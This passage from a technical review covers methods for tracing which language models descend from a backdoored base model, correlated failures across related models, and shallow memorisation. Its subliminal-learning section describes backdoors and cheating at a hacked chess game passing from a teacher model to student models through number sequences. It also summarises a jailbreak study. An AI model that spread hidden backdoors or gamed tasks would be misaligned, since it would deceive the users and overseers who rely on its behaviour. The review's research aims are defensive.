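|---|---|---|---|
| Separately trained on identical data | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned model and its documented base | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
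| Two sizes from one model line | 36 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 30 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Unrelated, as far as the records go | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The models in the top row are three sizes of Pythia, which share no weights. On average, they were still closer to one another than the three fine-tuned models were to their own bases, although one fine-tuned model scored 0.57 against its base, higher than any pair of these Pythia models. The fine-tuned models are unusually difficult cases because DeepSeek trained them to imitate its R1 model. Two ordinary chat versions of Qwen2.5 scored 0.76 and 0.81 against their bases, well above any pair of models that shared only training data.

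Shared training data also makes models from different developers more similar. RWKV-4 has a different kind of architecture from Pythia but learned from the same public text collection, the Pile. Its corrected score against Pythia, measured on the final output, was 0.43, the same as between Pythia models. Cerebras-GPT, which comes from another organisation and uses another tokenizer, scored 0.35, while unrelated pairs scored 0.15. Similar ability cannot fully explain these scores, because two Pythia models already had a corrected score of 0.25 after 0.7 per cent of their training, when the one whose accuracy the researchers tracked could answer almost none of the factual prompts.

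An investigator could guard against this by including a control trained on the same data as the suspected parent. That is often impossible, since developers rarely name the datasets used to train public models.

#### The same specialism

Two medical models may give similar answers because there are few sensible ways to finish a medical sentence. If all the controls are general models, the suspected medical parent's answers will be much closer than theirs to those of the model being tested, whether or not the two medical models are related. The baseline is then too low, and the ordinary similarity between models in the same field looks like evidence of descent.

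#### A common teacher

Models that learned from the same teacher's answers may also resemble one another. Among the models trained on R1's answers, the 14-billion-parameter model was closest to the 32-billion one, with a similarity score of 0.47, compared with 0.46 for its own base, Qwen2.5-14B. The two trained models started from different bases, so a defect in one base may not be present in the other.

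Wu, Zhao and Chen also measured how often 13 models gave the same first token as DeepSeek-V3, which they treat as the teacher. The R1 imitator made from Llama-3.1-8B agreed 79 per cent of the time and Llama-3.1-8B itself 69 per cent, which suggests that imitation moved the model towards the teacher. But two Qwen3 models outside the imitator group agreed 86 per cent of the time, and the imitators as a group did not differ significantly from the rest. This comparison is therefore weak evidence that one model was trained to imitate another.

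### Convergence between families

Baselines can also go out of date. Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, gave 10,000 benchmark prompts to 32 models from six families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen, Llama and Mistral). They embedded the complete replies and measured how far each model was from the models of other families. This distance tended to be smaller for models released later, though 21 of the 32 models still had their nearest neighbour in their own family.

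The downward trend also appeared with three other embedding models. The correlations were between −0.52 and −0.55, so release date accounts for less than a third of the variation. The two clearest outliers, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-72B, are among the eight oldest models in the set and may make the trend look steeper than it is for recent releases.

If unrelated models are becoming more alike, old control models set too low a baseline for new suspects. Suppose a suspect from 2026 matches the best of ten controls from 2024 on 40 per cent of 1,000 prompts, and matches its supposed parent, also from 2026, on 50 per cent. The z-value is about 4.5, a clear pass. But if the suspect matches an unrelated model from 2026 on 52 per cent, the supposed parent isn't the closest model. Investigators should therefore choose controls of about the same age as the supposed parent and update them regularly.

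It is unclear how quickly a baseline goes out of date. Qiao and colleagues compared whole answers to benchmark questions, and two models that both answer correctly tend to write similar things. The next tokens that models predict on random sentences may be converging more slowly, or not at all.

### Why real descendants can fail

A negative result means only that the evidence of descent was too weak. The test can identify a derived model's parent only if the parent is the closest model to it. Among the derived models that Nikolić and colleagues tested, this was true for 93 per cent of the larger models and 89 per cent of the smaller ones, so the test cannot identify the parents of the rest.

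Heavy further training can hide a real parent. In *TokenPrint*, the R1 imitator made from Llama-3.1-8B scored only 0.29 against its base, not far above the average of 0.22 for unrelated pairs. An investigator can also miss a real parent if the controls include its relatives. For this model and for the 32-billion-parameter imitator made from Qwen, the chat version of the base scored slightly higher than the base, so an investigator who had used the chat version as a control would have rejected the true parent.

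#### Different prompt formats

A service's chat format can also lower agreement. In *STEMMA*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) measured the share of matching next tokens on 770 pairs of models. When every model received plain text, related pairs almost always scored higher than unrelated ones, with an AUC of 0.988. When each model received prompts in its usual format, the AUC was 0.556, barely better than guessing. They used the raw share without control models. Controls might have helped, since a chat format probably lowers the suspect's agreement with them too.

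Their own method, Stemma, avoids the problem by using multiple-choice questions, where the wording of the reply doesn't matter. From 3,000 exam questions, it selects 40 that the suspected parent answers wrongly. For each question, the parent must favour the same wrong option when the options are reordered, and an unrelated model must usually choose something else. The investigator then asks the suspected descendant each question with the options in four orders and counts how many of the 160 replies repeat the parent's mistake.

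In one example, Qwen2.5-7B made the same choice as its chat version on 39 of the 40 selected questions, and the same choice as Qwen3-1.7B, a chat model made from a different base, on 10. On 40 random questions, it agreed with its chat version on 32 and with Qwen3-1.7B on 21. Across the 770 pairs, the AUC was 0.967. It was 0.995 in another experiment, in which the researchers varied system prompts, temperature and other settings but not the weights.

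With a cut-off that accepted 1 per cent of unrelated pairs, Stemma found 87.8 per cent of the related ones. If 10 of the organisation's 200 models descended from the defective base, the organisation could expect to find about nine of them and wrongly flag about two of the other 190. Nearly a fifth of the flagged models would be false alarms, despite the 1 per cent error rate, because unrelated models far outnumber related ones.

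#### Deliberate disguise

Neither Nikolić and colleagues nor Zhang, Safronov and Martin tested their methods against someone trying to hide a model's origin. A developer who knew roughly what the tester would ask could alter the model's replies to such prompts. Keeping the prompts secret and drawing them from several sources both help prevent this.

In *RAFP* (Tsai, Liang and colleagues, 2025), the owner of a base model searches for near-gibberish prompts that reliably trigger a particular reply and that ordinary use would almost never produce. The owner then publishes a cryptographic hash of each prompt and its reply, which commits the owner to the pair without revealing it. If a suspect model later gives the same replies, the owner can reveal a pair and show that it predates the dispute. The owner needs the base model's weights to find the prompts, but can check the suspect model with only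 text access.

Tsai and colleagues argue that fine-tuning rarely disturbs these replies because its data contains almost nothing like the prompts. Their proof covers a single training step and assumes that ordinary examples raise the probability of the secret reply about as often as they lower it. Fine-tuning takes many steps, and small changes can add up, so determining whether the replies survive mostly requires experiments.

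### Comparing the methods

The three methods for comparing arbitrary pairs differ in the access they need as well as in what their researchers measured:

| Method | Access to the suspected parent | Access to the suspect | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance test | Text replies | Text replies | 90–95% precision, 80–90% recall |
| TokenPrint | Internal activations | Internal activations | AUC 0.859 |
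| Stemma | Next-token scores | Text replies | AUC 0.967 |

*TokenPrint* also reports an AUC of 0.87 using only the top five tokens of the final output, so the method could work with a service that reveals them. The organisation could use Stemma on its rented models if it can download the suspected parent.

The two AUCs are not directly comparable. Most of the "same-lineage" pairs in *TokenPrint* are different sizes of one model line, such as Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and the R1 imitators count as a different lineage from their bases. Its AUC of 0.859 therefore mainly measures how well it recognises a developer's model line. Stemma's related pairs descend from the same pretrained model, which is closer to what the organisation needs to know. When used to find an exact parent, TokenPrint ranked the true base first for one of five R1 imitators and second for the other four.

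### What a positive result leaves open

A positive result doesn't show which model came first, because the share of matching tokens is the same in both directions. Two models built from a common base may also pass, even if neither descends from the other.

Descent from another model does not show that anyone broke a licence. Many licences allow fine-tuning, so whether there was a breach depends on the terms and on what the developer did, as in the Pangu dispute. Zhang, Safronov and Martin warn that a false accusation can cause legal and reputational harm, and advise against relying on a similarity score alone for attribution or enforcement.

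For the organisation, the most important limitation is that this test does not show whether a model has the backdoor. A suspect model can match the defective base model on 62 per cent of random sentences and still be free of the backdoor, so a positive result is only a good reason to test that model for it early.

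## Whether related models fail on the same inputs

Knowing which models descend from a defective base helps locate a fault only if related models fail on the same inputs more often than unrelated models do. Unrelated models share many failures too, because nearly every model gets some of the same inputs wrong. Accurate models also agree with one another because they give the same correct answers. A measure of shared failure therefore has to subtract the overlap expected if the models were unrelated.

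### Agreement beyond accuracy

If two models each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly and make their mistakes independently, both will be right on 81 per cent of the questions and both wrong on 1 per cent, so they will agree on 82 per cent because of their accuracy alone. Two independent models with 50 per cent accuracy would agree on only 50 per cent. An older measure, error consistency, corrects for this chance agreement but counts two wrong answers as agreement even when the models chose different options.

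Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure for multiple-choice questions called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement):

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

To get the observed agreement, c_obs, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option, add up the products for each question, and average over all questions. This is how often the models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. The expected agreement is

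c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) × m

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and m is the average of 1/(number of options − 1). It assumes that each model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. CAPA is 0 if two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and negative if they agree less often than that.

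If the probabilities are hidden, an investigator can give the chosen option a probability of 1. For example, two models might take a test of 100 questions with four options each. Both are right on 70 questions, each is wrong alone on 10, and both are wrong on the last 10. Each model is 80 per cent accurate, so c_exp is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 0.653.

| On the last ten questions, the models give | Observed agreement | CAPA | Error consistency |
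|---|---|---|---|
| the same wrong answers | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| different wrong answers | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.38 |

Comparing probabilities instead of chosen answers prevents a tiny difference from looking like a disagreement. If one model gives two options probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and another gives them 0.49 and 0.51, the models choose different answers even though their probabilities are almost identical.

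But it also makes CAPA depend on confidence. Suppose two exact copies of a model give the correct option a probability of 0.8 on every question and split the rest equally among three wrong options. Their observed agreement is 0.64 + 3 × 0.067², which is again 0.653, so their CAPA is 0. A low value can therefore reflect low confidence rather than differences between the models, so it is worth calculating CAPA from the chosen answers as well.

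Goel and colleagues used the measure to study models as judges of other models' answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 per cent of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the same questions, with 51 per cent against 41 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers corrected for accuracy. An organisation that uses one model to check another should therefore avoid pairing closely related models, because the checker may accept mistakes it would make itself.

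### A shared maker and shared mistakes

Another way to reduce the influence of accuracy is to look only at questions that both models got wrong. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models chose the same wrong option on such questions. They used answers from two public leaderboards, one on Hugging Face (349 models, 12,032 questions) and Stanford's Helm (71 models, 14,042 questions).

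When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42.3 per cent of the time on Hugging Face and about 60 per cent on Helm. If they had picked wrong options at random, they would have matched 12.7 per cent of the time on Hugging Face and 33.3 per cent on Helm. The random rate is lower on Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options, while Helm's have four.

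Kim and colleagues then used a regression to separate the influences on each pair:

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, different companies | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| One model more accurate by one standard deviation | +1.3 to 1.4 points | +5.4 to 5.5 points |
| Extra if both are more accurate by that much | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

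On Helm, making both models one standard deviation more accurate adds 13.5 points, about six times as much as sharing a company does. On Hugging Face it adds 5.0 points, slightly less than sharing a company does. The Hugging Face leaderboard lists open models, many of them fine-tunes, so models from the same company may more often share weights there. But models with different bases can also share a company or an architecture, so neither establishes common descent.

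Some pairs agreed far more often than these averages. Llama-3.2-90B-Vision, which handles images and text, gave the same answer as the related text-only model, Llama-3.1-70B, on 97 per cent of the questions both got wrong. For Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3, the figure was 99.87 per cent, and the questions both got wrong made up about 22 per cent of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between those two models. Such close agreement is a good reason to run a provenance test, though an error in the leaderboard's data might also explain it.

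### Tempting wrong answers

Wrong options are rarely equally attractive, although a baseline of random choice assumes they are. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer. On six of the seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct, so faulty questions explain the agreement there, whatever the models' ancestry.

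Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimate how tempting the wrong answers are from the behaviour of other models. They had 38 models answer every question on ten benchmarks five times. For each pair of models, they matched every answer from one with every answer from the other and set aside the matches in which both were right. They then measured the share of the remaining matches in which both models gave the same wrong answer. The expected share is

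expected = pᵢpⱼ / (pᵢ + pⱼ − pᵢpⱼ) × h

where pᵢ and pⱼ are the two models' error rates and h is how often two wrong answers from the other 36 models coincide on the same question. The fraction is the chance that both models are wrong, given that at least one is. As with CAPA, the final score is the observed excess divided by the largest possible excess.

For example, suppose two models are each wrong 40 per cent of the time, and they give the same wrong answer on 20 per cent of the questions that at least one of them gets wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.16/0.64, or 25 per cent, of those questions. With four options and equally tempting wrong answers, h would be one third, the expected share of identical wrong answers 8.3 per cent and the score 0.13. If wrong answers from other models coincide 60 per cent of the time, the expected share rises to 15 per cent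 and the score falls to 0.06, so over half of the apparent excess came from some wrong options being more tempting than others.

Tieman and Markou also tested whether models that write similarly fail on the same inputs. They gave the same 38 models 100 open-ended prompts and compared the replies in two ways. The first used sentence embeddings, as LLM DNA does. The second used a compression program, which can store two texts together in less space if they share patterns, and corrected for how often each character occurs.

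Similarity of meaning made almost no difference to shared failure. The average shared-failure score was 0.141 for the pairs with the most similar replies and 0.139 for those with the least similar. With the compression measure, the average fell from 0.167 to 0.086. Shared failure is only weakly related to the compression measure. The rank correlation is −0.216 after controlling for ability and meaning, which accounts for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in the ranks. Few of the pairs were close relatives, and a collection of fine-tunes might behave differently, but the result counts against assuming that two models will make the same mistakes because their embedded replies are close together.

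### Failure profiles across pretraining runs

The studies above compare models that differ in training data, size and maker all at once, so they can't isolate the effect of common ancestry. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) varied these factors separately. A jailbreak is a prompt that surrounds a harmful request with wording meant to stop the model from refusing it.

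Chang and colleagues started from DataDecide, a public collection of base models. It includes three pretraining runs of a 1-billion-parameter model on each of 25 data recipes, which are pretraining datasets that differ in their sources and filtering. Runs on the same recipe differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. They then gave all 75 base models the same post-training, the fine-tuning that makes a model follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They did this twice for each base model, using two seeds that changed only the order of the training examples, which produced 150 models.

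Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. WildGuard, a classifier for model replies, labeled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. A model's failure profile is the list of its non-refusal rates, one for each prompt.

#### Removing the sampling noise

Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a failure rate, so even two identical models would have slightly different profiles. Chang and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each correlation by √(ρ₁ρ₂), where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the two models' reliabilities. They estimated a model's reliability by comparing the profile from its odd-numbered answers with the profile from its even-numbered ones. In one batch of twelve models, the raw correlation between copies from one pretraining run was 0.930. With reliabilities of about 0.945, the corrected correlation is 0.984.

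#### The run matters more than the data

| What the two models share | Correlation of failure profiles | Reliable failures that carry over | Failure rate on the first model's worst tenth of prompts, relative to that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 99.4% |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 91.9% |

Changing the pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. For all 25 data recipes, the correlation was highest for pairs that shared a run, lower for pairs that shared only the data, and lowest for pairs that shared neither. In smaller models trained on one of the recipes, the gap between sharing a run and sharing only the data was 0.204 at 150 million parameters and 0.211 at 300 million. It is unknown whether this gap is as large in models much bigger than 1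 billion parameters.

A reliable failure is a prompt on which a model fails at least nine times in ten. Only 75.0 per cent of these failures carried over between copies from one run, even though the copies' profiles were almost perfectly correlated. The strict threshold probably explains part of the mismatch, since a prompt with a true failure rate near 90 per cent can fall on either side of it by chance. The figure matters to anyone who wants to test one copy in place of another.

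The last column of the table shows that the prompts that most often succeeded against one model succeeded nearly as often against an unrelated model, trained on different data in a different run. All the models tended to refuse the plainest requests and fail on the strongest attacks, which makes any two profiles look similar.

Chang and colleagues could remove much of this common pattern for 1,212 of the prompts, because each combined one of 300 harmful requests with one of 91 attack templates. For each model, they estimated how effective each template was and how easily the model refused each request, then subtracted both estimates. The gap between models from one run and models from different runs on the same data grew from 0.210 to 0.525. The pattern shared by copies of one run therefore consists largely of particular combinations of request and template that work, beyond a general weakness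 to certain templates.

The choice of run also affected which attack looked most dangerous. The same template was best on both models in 67 per cent of pairs from the same run, but in 27 per cent of pairs from different runs. When one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, their order reversed 2.2 per cent of the time on a copy from the same run and 25.3 per cent of the time on a model from another run on the same data.

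The data mattered more for how often a model failed overall. It accounted for 49 per cent of the variation between models in average failure rate, compared with 32 per cent for the pretraining run and 19 per cent for the post-training seed. These shares are imprecise, and the 95 per cent interval for the data's share is 12 to 70 per cent. Comparing two data recipes using one model for each still ranked them in the wrong order in 23.4 per cent of cases.

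#### A profile as a fingerprint

A failure profile can also identify a model's origin. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of the 75 runs as a reference and matched the other model from each run to the reference with the most similar profile. All 75 matches were correct, and 98 per cent were still correct when the profiles used only 50 randomly chosen prompts. It was much harder to identify the data recipe of a run that was not among the references. The method was correct in 24 cases out of 50, though guessing would have got only two right.

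In preliminary work, they found that the model card for the chat version of OLMo 2 1B, a model from the research institute Ai2, named the wrong base weights. They had tried to reproduce the chat version from those weights, but the failure rates of their version and Ai2's had a correlation of only 0.811, compared with 0.933 between two versions of their own. They then compared the weights and found that Ai2 had started from a different set in the same repository. When they started from that set, the correlation rose to 0.949. These values include sampling noise, so they are not directly comparable with those in the table.

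#### Running the same training again

Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with the same seed, starting weights and data order. After post-training, the average correlation between the three runs was 0.844, much closer to the 0.814 for different seeds on this data recipe than to the 0.985 for copies from one run.

Even with the same seed, graphics processors do not always perform calculations in the same order, which produces tiny rounding differences. In a separate check, the weights of two runs with the same seed differed after the first training step. By the end of pretraining, the first repeated run was 94 per cent as far from the original as two runs with different seeds were from each other. Sharing only the starting weights, or only the data order, did not detectably increase the correlation of failure profiles.

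So a supplier who retrains a base model from the same code, data and seed should expect the new model to fail on a different set of inputs. The organisation would need to repeat its tests on the replacement, even if the supplier describes it as the same model.

#### Errors by the classifier

The WildGuard classifier often misclassified refusals as failures. In an audit of replies from the 150 models, human annotators labelled 29.7 per cent as failures, while WildGuard labelled 54.9 per cent. It missed very few real failures, but nearly half of the replies it flagged were not failures. Correcting for these errors lowered the average failure rate across the models from 52.8 to 27.8 per cent.

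These errors could also inflate the main result. Two copies from one run often give very similar replies, and a classifier that makes the same mistake on both would make their profiles look more alike. To check this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 replies from four models without knowing which model had written them. The gap between sharing a run and sharing only the data was 0.156 on the human labels (95 per cent interval 0.036 to 0.294) and 0.203 on the classifier's labels for the same replies. So the effect does not come from the classifier alone, but four models are too few to measure its size precisely.

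### Relatives with different fine-tuning

The copies with a correlation of 0.984 were trained on the same post-training data in different orders. Most related models in real collections differ far more. One developer may fine-tune a base model on discharge letters, another on legal contracts and a third on code, and each may add different safety training or none.

Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that a profile identifies its pretraining run after a different fine-tune. They repeated the experiment on three base models with other safety data and found a gap of 0.178, compared with 0.175 for the original data. This shows that the gap doesn't depend on one particular safety dataset. But the copies in each comparison again shared one safety dataset, so the repeat didn't test whether a base model's profile survives a change of dataset.

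Other evidence suggests that some failures persist after fine-tuning. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuned models inherit weaknesses from their pretrained source. Chang and colleagues also cite Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), who found that a model's cognitive biases depend more on its base model than on its instruction-training data.

The Stemma provenance test also relies on inherited mistakes, but it selects the base model's most persistent and unusual errors. Its success therefore can't show what share of all the base model's errors would remain after fine-tuning.

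Fine-tuning can also change how often related models fail. Paul's harmful adapters complied with harmful requests more than twice as often as healthy adapters for the same base. In Helm and colleagues' toxicity experiment, a model's direct relatives predicted its toxicity less well than its nearest neighbour on the map did. Small differences before fine-tuning may also matter. Chang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Lu, Tang and Cavallaro in which branches of one pretraining run differed only in their last 1 per cent of training text, yet refused differently after identical post-training.

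These results are compatible if fine-tuning changes some kinds of behaviour much more than others. Training a model on legal contracts is unlikely to correct an odd mistake about chemistry, but safety training directly changes what the model refuses. Models with the same base don't necessarily share faults that come from the fine-tuning data, such as shallow memorisation.

A direct test would be to fine-tune several base models on each of several varied datasets, then run every model on the same prompts. If ancestry matters more than fine-tuning data, the medical and legal versions of one base should have more similar failure profiles than two medical versions of different bases. Without such a test, the organisation can't assume that its 40 suspected descendants fail on the same prompts.

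### Subliminal learning

Relatives can also acquire a common trait after they have separated. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through training data that has no apparent connection with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. Instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
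2. Discard any reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. Fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining sequences, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student sometimes names cats much more often than it did before, although its training data never mentioned an animal. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to shared starting weights. If both models started from the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers also tends to make it more like the teacher in other respects. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in Cloud and colleagues' experiments, a preference for owls passed between models with the same base but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

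#### Backdoors and cheating

Dubiński and colleagues showed that backdoors can spread in the same way as a harmless fondness for owls. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, then had it generate number sequences. They trained a student with the same base model on these sequences, using the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each step. The training data contained no names or French. The student still answered in French on 23.5 per cent of prompts with female names and on none of those with male names.

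In another experiment, the teacher cheated at a chess task that a player could win only by hacking the game. Students trained on its number sequences attempted to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model. Students trained on numbers from an unaltered teacher did so in at most 7.3 per cent, so training on numbers alone did not cause the increase.

The trait that appears in the student may also differ from the one in the teacher. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can gain more in a related trait than in the teacher's own, so testing only for the original trait may miss a change.

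#### How reliably traits spread

The effect can depend heavily on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model, with its default system prompt in place, on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves. The student named wolves in 50.4 per cent of its replies with the same prompt but in only 12.9 per cent with no system prompt, compared with 8.9 per cent before training. An organisation that tested this model without its usual system prompt could easily miss the preference.

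Nief and colleagues also found that transfer was strongest at intermediate adapter ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They conclude that transfer is a fragile side effect of adapters. Tang, Anand and Paulo dispute this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), because they obtained transfer without adapters in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model.

Whether a shared base is strictly necessary is also in dispute. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. After training on numbers from a cat-loving OLMo teacher, for example, a Qwen student named cats 1.2 per cent of the time, down from 2.0 per cent. Tang and colleagues did find transfer between separately pretrained models, but it was usually tiny:

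| What the Pythia teacher and student share | Students that exceeded every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The whole pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The gain is the increase in the probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal, compared with a control student trained on numbers from an unaltered model. The medians include only students that exceeded every control, so they overstate the typical effect, especially in the lower rows.

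Sharing only the starting weights helped these Pythia models, but it did not make failure profiles more alike in the jailbreak study. It also gave no clear advantage in Tang and colleagues' own tests on OLMo models, so its importance may vary between model families. Sharing a complete pretraining run had by far the largest effect in both studies.

Part of the signal seems to lie in how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's number sequences with random ones that had the same frequencies. These preserved 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models. Checking training data for suspicious words would miss both kinds of signal.

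Through subliminal learning, a model can acquire a fault from a sibling as well as from its parent. If one of the organisation's teams fine-tunes a clean model on text generated by a defective relative, the backdoor could return even if every sentence looks harmless. A register that lists only parent models would not show where the fault came from, so it should also record which model generated any synthetic training data.

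## Finding fine-tuned models that memorise without understanding

Fine-tuning can teach a model facts that it recites correctly but cannot apply. For example, a model fine-tuned on a hospital's drug handbook might correctly state that an enzyme breaks down one drug and that a second drug blocks this enzyme, but fail to conclude that the two drugs interact. A test made from the handbook's own questions would not reveal this fault, called shallow memorisation. The fault arises during fine-tuning, so a family tree of models can't show which ones have it.

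### Two meanings of "shallow"

"Shallow" can mean that a model recalls a fact but can't use it, or that it stores the fact in only a few of its layers. The first meaning is about behaviour and the second is about location, and a model could be shallow in either sense without the other. People also call the layers nearest the input shallow, but neither meaning here implies that the fact is in those layers.

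Memorised material usually involves many layers. In *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, Dankers and Titov (2024) fine-tuned four small 12-layer models on 12 classification tasks. They gave 15 per cent of the training examples a wrong label, which a model can reproduce only by memorising it. They then replaced some of the layers with those of a twin trained on the correct labels. In the two tasks they examined most closely, they had to replace 7 to 10 layers to undo the memorisation completely. Replacing a single layer usually had little effect.

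Early layers mattered more on average, but the pattern depended on the task, and the tasks that relied on deeper layers were largely the same across the four models. So two fine-tunes can have different layer profiles because they learned different tasks, even if both understand their tasks equally well.

Studies disagree about where models store the text they repeat word for word. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) cites one group that traced this memorisation to the lower layers and another that reduced it by switching off attention in the highest layers. An investigator therefore can't safely diagnose shallow memorisation from where a model stores something, and has to test whether the model can use it.

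### The gap between knowing and using

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*. They took facts from a biomedical and an academic database and checked that none of six base models could answer more than 6 per cent of questions about them. They then trained an adapter for each model on 1,000 facts at a time, written as questions and answers.

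One pair of training questions asks which gene or protein is expressed in the embryo (IGFBP3) and which drug targets IGFBP3 (mecasermin). The test question combines them by asking which drug targets the genes or proteins expressed in the embryo. The model is not trained on this question, but it has learned both facts needed to answer it.

The biomedical results were as follows. The last column comes from an intervention described below.

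| Model | Recall of single facts | Two-step questions | Two-step questions with the best patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99.8% | 7.8% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.7% | 11.4% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6% | 12.4% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99.4% | 10.2% | 31.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99.3% | 12.6% | 40.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.6% | 18.2% | 45.8% |

On the academic facts, recall was 97.4 to 99.1 per cent, but two-step accuracy was only 4.6 to 8.2 per cent. Forgotten facts can't explain the gap, because even a model with 97.4 per cent recall would know both facts for about 95 per cent of the questions if its errors were independent.

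Larger models did little better. On the biomedical facts, two-step accuracy stayed between 8 and 18 per cent whenever the researchers injected at least 100 facts. Asking for two written reasoning steps helped some models a lot, raising Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 12.4 to 39.0 per cent. Any comparison between models therefore has to let either all of them or none of them write out their reasoning.

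The choice of test question also matters. The models scored 77 to 98 per cent on questions such as which protein carries both of two drugs. They had memorised that protein as the answer for each drug separately, so they could answer correctly by repeating it, without combining the two facts.

Dai and colleagues also injected the facts for one question at a time and tested the model after every pass through the data. Models trained with adapters recalled the facts after about 10 passes. By the end, they answered only about a third of the two-step questions correctly, and they began to answer some of these reliably about five or six passes after recall. An investigator who tests a model soon after it has memorised its data may therefore find a gap between recall and two-step reasoning that a little more training would narrow.

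When the researchers trained all the weights, the Qwen models reached about 60 per cent and the Llama models about 31 per cent. The base model and the training method both affect the gap, so a low score doesn't by itself show that something was wrong with the fine-tuning data.

### Self-patching

Failing to use a fact could mean that the model stored it in a form fit only for recitation. It could also mean that a usable form exists inside the network but does not reach the layers that do the reasoning. Dai and colleagues used a method called self-patching to look for evidence of the second explanation:

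1. Give the model a two-step question that it gets wrong, and save the activations for the words that name the starting point ("embryo" in the example) at one layer, the source.
2. Run the same question again. At another layer, the target, replace the activations for those words with the saved ones.
3. Let the remaining layers continue as usual, and check whether the model now gives the right answer.
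4. Repeat this for every pair of source and target layers.

The result is a square map with one cell for each pair. Cells on the diagonal have the same source and target, so they show the unaltered model. A correct answer off the diagonal suggests that the model had the information, but not in the right layer.

With the best patch for each question, two-step accuracy rose by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2 across the six models and two databases. The most useful source layers formed an early cluster and a late cluster, and activations from both helped when moved to the middle layers. This is further evidence that knowledge a model can't use isn't always confined to its early layers.

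The timing also fits this explanation. For questions that a model eventually learned to answer, at least one patch already restored the answer at first recall in 73 per cent of runs for Llama-3.1-8B and 63 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. Without a patch, Llama answered 12 per cent of these questions at that point and Qwen answered 5 per cent.

#### Why the gains are best-case figures

A question counts as recovered if any pair of layers produces the right answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 28 layers, so each question gets 784 chances, one for each pair. Someone who did not already know the answer could not tell which pair to trust.

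Some of these successes may be accidental. As a control, patching in activations from an unrelated question raised the same model's score from 7.8 to 15.0 per cent, compared with 44.0 per cent for activations from the same question. But the control only copied activations into the layer they came from, so it had 28 chances to succeed instead of 784. A fair control would try every pair of source and target layers, and might score well above 15 per cent.

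In another, more reassuring check, the researchers patched activations from the single-fact question about the embryo into the two-step question. Mostly the same pairs of layers helped as before, with a correlation of 0.80 between the two maps. This suggests that the patch carries the learned fact, though it doesn't show how much of the gain is real.

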